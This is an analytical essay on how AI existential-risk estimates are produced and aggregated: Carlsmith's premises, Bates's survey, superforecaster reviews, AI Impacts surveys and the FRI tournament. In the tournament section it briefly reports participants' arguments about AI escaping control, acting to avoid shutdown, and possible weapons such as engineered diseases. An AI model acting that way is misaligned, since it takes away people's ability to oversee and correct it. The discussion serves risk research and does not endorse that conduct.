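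The median is a sensible choice when some answers may be careless or mistaken. For instance, the second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise, and the median would be the same whether that person's total was 0.001% or 1%. But the median is just as insensitive to extreme answers from people who have good reasons for them.

The arithmetic mean suits a funder who thinks one of the twelve reviewers has the right probability, but she has no idea which. She gives each reviewer's estimate a one in twelve chance of being right, so her overall probability is the simple average.

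The geometric mean makes more sense if the reviewers all read the same evidence with some error and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Forecasters often apply it to odds instead of probabilities, which gives about 1.3% here. In either form, a single answer close to zero can pull the result down almost without limit.

### Bates's 1.6%

The main dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* became its choice of average. Bates, who has a background in health economics, entered the essay in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its probabilities about AI. Its central estimate of the probability of catastrophe, if AGI arrives, was 15%, and it said that a figure such as 3% would greatly change its plans.

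Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI arrives, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

Bates argues that this calculation hides how much the answers vary. His essay uses a method that Ord had developed with Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler for a different problem. A computer draws a value for each step from the spread of survey answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. One low value is enough to make the product low, so most of the products are small and a few are very large. About a third were below 1%, more than half were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric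 mean of the odds.

The arithmetic mean of the same simulated totals is 9.65%. A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in judging the contest, argued that a funder should use this figure because expected value depends on the arithmetic mean. Suppose an event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and a bet pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The bettor loses $19 on average if the probability is 1% and gains $29 on average if it is 49%, so she should accept. If she instead used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a probability of about 9%, she would wrongly refuse.

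The same goes for a grant that would cut the risk by a fixed share, so the simulation is a much weaker reason for the Future Fund to change its plans than the 1.6% figure makes it seem.

Bates agreed that the choice of average decided whether the essay should change the fund's betting odds, but thought any single average was a poor guide, like ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number. The essay recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, starting with whether alignment is easy. That is good advice whichever average is used, since a funder who learned the answer could avoid wasting a lot of money.

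The simulated spread reflects differences of opinion. A third of the combinations of survey answers gave a risk below 1%, but this doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that the risk is that low. Bates also limits the conclusion to catastrophes that require every step in a chain to go wrong.

### Whether long chains mislead

Several reviewers thought Carlsmith's method would produce low numbers whatever the facts. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve multiply to 7%.

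Forecasters may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. By the disempowerment step, AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, which means that testing failed and any warnings weren't enough. A forecaster who still pictures today's institutions will underestimate the chance of further failure. A catastrophe can also happen even if one of the premises is false, perhaps because somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

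Carlsmith acknowledges all of this. He calls the product of his six probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. He also reworked the argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%, though he concedes that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps. His main reply is that a forecaster who makes one overall judgment can overlook how many things have to go wrong. A commenter on the *Draft report* added that good forecasters often break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

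Eli Lifland, the forecaster whose total was 30%, objects in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the premises describe how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe. He says they could instead describe how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety also takes six steps, each with an 80% chance of success, humanity has only a 26% chance of getting there. Soares made a similar point. Neither way of dividing the problem is neutral, and if a forecaster's answer depends heavily on the choice, her judgment is unstable.

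The survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* roughly tests the objection, because respondents also estimated the final probability directly. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. These gaps are consistent with the objection, but they are far too small to explain the difference between Soares's and Thorstad's estimates. Most of the reviewers used the same six steps, so the number of steps can't explain their disagreement.

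### Superforecasters on the same premises

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published a review of Carlsmith's report by superforecasters. The Future Fund had started the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took it over under a $231,000 contract. The forecasters, some of whom had expertise in AI, first wrote reviews and gave probabilities on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

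Carlsmith gives the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

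Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median. This is weak evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy, because when they were working alone, their six medians multiplied to about 0.9%, which was higher than their median overall estimate of 0.3%. The product of a group's medians needn't match the median of its members' products, so neither gap is much evidence of how any one forecaster reasoned.

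Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar odds of a trillion-dollar disaster. His first four figures multiply to 13.5% and theirs to about 10%. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe. He puts that chance at 38%, while their medians imply 2%. The superforecasters accepted that AI might escape control and do enormous harm, but they mostly expected people to regain control, and many doubted that losing it would ruin the future.

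In answer to an additional question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of AGI arriving by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for Carlsmith's systems. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers. He also sees less reason to defer to superforecasters on the last premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. He accepts that their lower numbers should make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more confident.

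Breaking the estimate into six steps shows that this disagreement is mostly about what happens after a disaster, which readers couldn't learn by comparing 5% with 1%. But it provides no evidence about whether governments and companies could regain control of AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

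## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety leaders

Carlsmith warned that the people he talks to most about AI already worry about it, and the same may well be true of Ord. Defenders of the headline estimates often respond by citing surveys of AI researchers in general, few of whom study the dangers of AI professionally. The best known are four surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Ord took his 50% chance that advanced AI will be developed from the first survey, from 2016.

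### Four surveys and several wordings

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. It drew on two conferences until 2023, when it expanded to six venues, contacted about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. The response rate fell from about 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and roughly 10% in 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey results for 2022 and 2023. Every respondent had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

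Each respondent also received one randomly chosen question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances", and another gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third, new in 2023, limited the general question to the next 100 years.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
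|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control version of the question should get a lower probability than the general one. Yet its median answer was higher in both 2022 and 2023. Chance may explain much of the gap, because different people answered the two versions, and in 2023 the shares who gave at least 10% differed by only four percentage points.

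The means differ more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version, while the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%. It seems the second mean should be higher, because "extremely bad" could cover disasters other than extinction, and that question also assumed that very capable AI arrives. Researchers probably assign extinction a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

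Wording also affects their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task put that year 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The gap Fodor noticed in the first survey between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations was still 69 years in 2023.

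AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The 1,489 answers on extinction or disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). The commentator Richard Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

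If these figures are for the general version, the median doubled in about a year. A small shift in opinion could have caused this, because 47% of researchers had already given at least 10% in 2023. The median would have reached 10% if three or four more in every hundred had done the same. The mean rose by less than two percentage points.

News reports often call these figures the risk of extinction. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share is low. The questions about disempowerment are therefore closer to Ord's concept of existential catastrophe than to the tournament's concept of extinction.

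### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't respond, and their views may differ from the respondents'. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat.

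In a January 2024 discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much non-response could affect the results. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the true share would be only about 20%.

The median could move even more easily. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, only half of the researchers invited would hold that view, and any larger difference would bring the median below 5%. Response rates do vary this much between some groups. Women, who made up only about a tenth of the researchers, responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate.

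Grace thinks non-response is unlikely to have distorted the results much. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to the word "extinction". Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher probabilities, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

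Her best check was to look at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so an influx of people especially interested in AI risk can't explain the headline figure.

That leaves the possibility that too few sceptics like Dietterich took part. AI Impacts can't detect this by comparing respondents, because the missing sceptics aren't among them. Grace suggests testing for it by paying some researchers much more than the usual $50 and seeing what difference it makes. If the extra respondents were much less worried, the published medians would be too high.

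Her check on people who had barely thought about the subject also makes the 5% less informative. If their median is the same as everyone else's, 5% may be the answer researchers give when they have no settled view but don't want to rule something out. A different team asked AI researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019 and got a median of 2% for the worst one.

Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She values them partly because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk. The surveys are good evidence against that assumption, and would be even if the true median were 2%.

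University College London (UCL) instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers suggest that they aren't very concerned about existential threats. Intelligibberish covered the survey under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). UCL's response rate was only 4%, so non-response could have distorted its results too.

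The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still mention misinformation first when asked what worries her. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the most common concern was the spread of false information, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### People who work on the danger

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

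These respondents selected themselves by choosing to work on the subject, attend the summit and publish their answers. The organisers also chose whom to invite. One critic called the process an echo chamber, saying that the organisers had invited people who shared an outlook, recommended memos by some of its leading figures and then polled the invitees. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

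Some of the gap between these answers and Ord's 10% may also come from how the question was worded. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Ord wouldn't count disempowerment that didn't make the future bad as an existential catastrophe.

Self-selection can affect public audiences as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to a slightly modified form of AI Impacts' general question before the event. The broader surveys are therefore a better guide to what AI researchers think, despite their low response rates.

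### How a community might inflate its estimates

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single AI safety community, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

A newcomer might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who take it seriously, and then apply for a grant from a funder who does too. Someone who finds the arguments weak could drop out at any stage. The people who remain will mostly agree, even if the arguments persuade only a small share of those who hear them. But describing this process doesn't show how much it raises anyone's estimate, or whether the people who dropped out were right.

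Published numbers can also influence later ones, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same week, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

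Estimates of 10% appear for quite different events. Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe within a century. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports that a panel of more than 270 experts convened by the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimated a 10% chance, without further safeguards, of AI causing over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. The right answer to all of these questions is unlikely to be 10%. People may be using it to mean "unlikely, but much too likely to ignore". Anchoring could produce this pattern, but so could a preference for round numbers.

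The XPT's published medians may themselves have become an anchor. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that if a future tournament rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, they could repeat those medians.

If people give high estimates to signal commitment, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, they should give higher figures under their own names than anonymously. The existing surveys can't show whether this happens. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, which describes an anonymised survey, noted that three earlier anonymised surveys had produced notably lower figures. But those surveys reached different people, so they don't show how anonymity affects a person's answer. Someone could test this by telling a random half of respondents that their names will appear beside their estimates.

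### Optimists select themselves too

Selection can also make a group too optimistic. Researchers who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, and many who do build it have careers and money that depend on its success.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies about the danger from AI, according to SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't representative, but their accounts show how worried people can leave the pool of AI developers.

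It's hard to tell which effect is stronger among AI researchers. In 2023, 68% of AI Impacts' respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. By November 2026, more than half of AI researchers in a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions differ, so the increase in support for slowing down may be smaller than it looks.

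Many people work on AI safety because they found the arguments convincing. Such a heavily selected group may still be right, but an outsider should give little weight to how many of its members agree, and has to examine the arguments herself. If a conference invites only people who accept an argument, she learns almost nothing about whether it is sound from hearing that all 59 respondents accept it.

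The same caution applies to people who aren't worried, some of whom may never have encountered the arguments. Severin Field surveyed AI experts in 2025 to find out why they disagree about the risk. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Researchers could test the first explanation by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of AI experts and comparing the two halves' estimates.

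## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 80 experts on dangers to humanity and 89 superforecasters, most of whom did not study those dangers (one of FRI's early posts swaps the two totals). Between June and October 2022, the two groups answered 59 questions and debated the dangers with each other. The participants made their last changes to their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

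Ezra Karger, an economist who is FRI's research director, explains the motive for the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Many people cited the table of forecasts in *The Precipice*, but the forecasts all came from one philosopher, who couldn't know every field equally well. Karger and Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers, and they found no systematic attempt to ask them. The estimates of AI risk they did find used definitions ranging from AI that annoys people to AI that kills everyone. They spent about six months writing their own definitions, and the one for AI was about three pages long.

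### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts individually, then refined them in teams, which also wrote up the main arguments on each side. Superforecasters and experts had been taking part for months before they began arguing with each other. FRI offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and also predicted the other participants' forecasts accurately.

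One participant spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics, but often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that they asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have dropped most of the 59 questions to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human ability to far beyond it.

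### The forecasts for AI

Hadshar gives the medians for each group and date.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The gap between the groups shrinks for later dates. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but the ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and about eight for 2100. This is partly because the superforecasters expected powerful AI later. They put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 20%, though both groups thought it likely by 2100. (FRI let the philosopher Nick Bostrom decide whether AGI has arrived.) Going by the medians, about 92% of the extinction risk that the superforecasters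 saw this century falls after 2050, compared with about 63% for the experts.

The table also shows roughly where the groups disagree. Almost any extinction caused by AI would first be a catastrophe, so dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives the approximate chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. That chance is fairly similar for the two groups, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Most of the eightfold gap between their extinction forecasts comes from their catastrophe forecasts, where the experts' median is 5.6 times as high.

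The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises a year later gave odds similar to his for a trillion-dollar disaster. If the two panels think alike, the main disagreement is about whether an expensive disaster could grow into one that kills hundreds of millions of people.

In the teams' write-ups, some participants thought killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. Others listed weapons an AI might use, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might only have to succeed once.

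Participants also disagreed about whether AI systems would have a motive to cause harm. The sceptics said that the systems would have no ill intent and might look for resources in space. The worried participants replied that a system might act first to avoid being shut down, or might cause harm as a side effect, for instance by cooling the Earth to suit its hardware. Some participants expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

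The argument about remote places is a good one against extinction, but it is much weaker against Ord's broader category, which doesn't require everyone to die.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

FRI can reward forecasts for 2030 by comparing them with what happens, but no one would be alive to receive a reward for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. For dates after 2030, it therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

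Suppose Ana puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, but predicts a median of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. Ben puts the chance at 0.3%, and predicts medians of 0.1% and 1%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Ana's predictions are closer for both groups, so she scores better, even though Ben's own forecast is close to the superforecasters' median.

The hope is that predicting what a group of careful people will conclude takes much the same work as thinking carefully about the question. Some evidence suggests that people who make these predictions well also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do well on questions about the end of the century.

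The superforecasters scored higher than the experts, and within both groups higher scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts.

If these people really are the best forecasters, even 0.38% is too high. But the top fifth of the AI experts was five people, so its median is one person's answer. The superforecasters' lead also came from predicting one another, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar reports FRI's own caution that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and may know what their friends think.

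The scoring may also favour low estimates. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone with a low estimate would find it easier to guess the superforecasters' low median, whether or not she was right about the risk.

### Comparison with Ord

Both Ord and the superforecasters rank AI well above nuclear war as a threat to humanity's survival or prospects. The table compares more of their estimates, though the definitions and end dates differ.

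| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Natural risks | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2.3 |
| All sources | 16.7% | 1% | 17 |

Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on their size. That is roughly true of nuclear and natural risks. For AI and nuclear war it isn't, because Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous and the superforecasters' medians make it about five times as dangerous. If engineered pandemics are included, they don't agree on the order either. Ord puts these far above nuclear war, and the superforecasters put them well below it. (FRI asked about engineered diseases only in a quick survey after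 the tournament, because its funders were afraid of spreading dangerous ideas.)

Ord's figure for nuclear war should be noticeably higher than the superforecasters', because his category is broader than extinction and his period is longer, but it is only a third higher. The superforecasters may well think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone than he does. So it's a mistake to say they give a tiny probability to every way the world might end. They differ from Ord mainly on AI and engineered pandemics.

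### Who the experts were

FRI chose only 32 of the 80 experts for their knowledge of AI. Another 15 studied long-run risks in general, and the rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. FRI looked for experts at organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise.

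Many of the experts already cared about the subject. About 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The experts were also much more likely to drop out than the superforecasters, at rates of 51% and 19% according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. He suspects that superforecasters are used to spending their free time on forecasting, whereas an academic has to be unusually open to strange ideas to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. If unusually open people also find arguments about AI more convincing, the experts' median will be too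 high to represent experts in general. He suggests giving participants a personality test, and inviting academics who study unrelated subjects to see whether those who accept are just as worried.

These figures are a good reason not to treat the 3% as the view of AI researchers at large, but they are weaker evidence that effective altruism produced it. Going to a meetup is only a slight connection to the movement, and the 42% covers all the experts, not just those on AI. The experts also gave high estimates for risks that effective altruists usually don't rate highly. Another reader pointed out that the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' and more than five times Ord's.

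FRI found that people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. A general belief about how fragile the world is seems to explain this better than detailed knowledge of AI does. People may have held that belief before the tournament, and it could have led the worried ones to study existential risk.

### The spread behind the medians

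Forecasts varied enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. In an analyst's plot of individual answers from FRI's published data, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 among the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Thorstad's 0.00002%, which looked like an outlier among Carlsmith's reviewers, wouldn't have put him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters on a similar question.

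The AI experts were closer together but still disagreed widely. Apart from two very low answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. Their estimates of extinction by 2030 differed by around ten orders of magnitude. The 15 people who studied existential risk in general agreed the most, but their answers for 2100 still varied by a factor of ten to a hundred.

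The choice of average matters a great deal with answers like these, as it did for Carlsmith's reviewers. A single expert who is nearly certain of extinction raises the mean of 29 answers by more than three percentage points, which is more than the group's median. FRI used medians, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would be the same if every superforecaster below it had answered zero.

A reader of the announcement was surprised by how narrow the confidence intervals were. For the superforecasters' median risk of extinction from all causes, the upper bound of the 95% interval was only about twice the lower bound. Such an interval only estimates how much the median would vary if FRI had recruited different but similar people. It doesn't measure how uncertain each forecaster was or how wrong the group as a whole might be.

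### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed the general public and found that the form of the question could change the answer more than any difference of opinion between the experts and the superforecasters. Asked for a percentage, the median member of the public gave humanity a 5% chance of extinction by 2100. When FRI instead asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower.

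Neither number is likely to describe a settled belief. When someone who thinks extinction is possible but very improbable has to put a figure on that feeling, the scale seems to influence which figure they pick. In everyday life, people mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are neither very high nor very low, and hear "1 in a million" about lotteries.

FRI introduced the odds and the examples together, so the examples may have mattered more than the odds. One reader proposed testing this by giving some people percentages with rare examples, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and giving others odds with ordinary examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If people's answers depended mainly on which examples they saw, the format would matter little.

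An FRI employee, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it would be smaller for the tournament's main participants, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds had lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their median for extinction would have fallen from 3% to 0.03%.

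FRI's table of earlier estimates lists Fodor's as 0.0005%, but his calculation comes to 0.0005, or 0.05%. Someone apparently added a percent sign without moving the decimal point, so the table understates his estimate by a factor of 100.

Ord wrote his table as odds, with asteroids at 1 in 1,000,000 a few rows above AI, so any effect of the format should have lowered his estimate. The format is a more serious problem for surveys such as AI Impacts' than for Ord, because researchers who have never thought much about extinction answer them in percentages. When FRI asked the public for percentages, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%.

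### Whom to trust

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, and the tournament's results challenged that estimate. In *The Extinction Tournament*, he looks for reasons to dismiss the results but finds few.

He first considers whether the participants had bad incentives, since nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. But FRI offered its rewards mostly for other things, such as good arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events. The participants also had little to gain by distorting their answers. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

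He also doesn't think that either group was incompetent. Where good records exist, as for global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, both groups used them sensibly and gave similar answers. They disagreed about things that have never happened, including global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. This is what one would expect if the forecasters relied mostly on past cases for the easy questions and had to use their judgment for the hard ones.

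The superforecasters have a record of good judgment. Their careers also depend less on the answer, and they are perhaps less prone to groupthink than specialists who read each other's work. But they earned that record on questions that resolved within about two years. Karger adds that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from events with a true probability between 20% and 80%, and that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. Researchers can check a meteorologist's forecasts against results, but they would need millions of one-in-a-million predictions to check a forecaster's the same way.

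McCluskey's account also casts doubt on how well the experts knew the subject. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, he saw only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI says the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. He was no more impressed by many of the superforecasters, who assumed that recent progress was another round of hype. One of them thought it was a great mystery how a machine could ever understand cause and effect, but became less sure of this after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had spent decades on that problem.

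The best forecasters may not give the lowest estimates of AI risk. A reader of the announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, puts the risk higher than the average superforecaster does. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that groups like it have close ties to people who worry about AI.

Alexander moves part of the way, lowering his own estimate to between 20% and 25%. He thinks that people who believe the moon landings were fake should defer to experts, and that he should follow the same rule. But the arguments McCluskey reported struck him as poor, and he had heard them many times. He observes that the experts and superforecasters hadn't deferred to each other either. Few of them changed their minds in months of debate, which puzzled FRI enough that it organised a smaller, more intensive debate the following year.

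Karger says both groups might be wrong. The superforecasters may not know enough about AI, and the experts may be biased towards thinking their subject is dangerous. He compares the forecasts to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s and which are useful partly because they show how opinion changes. Tracking opinion is a sensible use for the tournament's numbers. The superforecasters' 0.38% is good evidence that people who are good at short-range prediction can listen to the case for a high risk and remain unconvinced.

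### Where the participants would put the money

The participants agreed more about how to divide resources among the risks than about the risks' probabilities. FRI asked both groups three questions about dividing resources, before and after the tournament. AI got the largest share in eleven of the twelve resulting answers. The exception was the superforecasters' post-tournament division of a hypothetical $50 billion, which gave the most to nuclear war.

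Only that question was about total spending. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI should get less total funding than nuclear war, but was getting too little at the time. They ranked AI first for extinction risk, and may also have cared more about extinction than about catastrophes that humanity would survive.

Anyone who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate as a reason to move money from AI to other existential risks has to explain why the superforecasters would have moved it from those risks to AI. However, they were choosing only among existential risks, and FRI didn't ask whether the money would do more good if spent on malaria nets.

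## The 2023 debate between sceptical and worried forecasters

Participants in the 2022 tournament argued for four months and had a financial reason to persuade each other, but few changed their forecasts much. If both sides were carefully weighing the same evidence, they should have ended up closer together. Karger and colleagues find this less puzzling if people mostly look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, an unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would forecast the same way.

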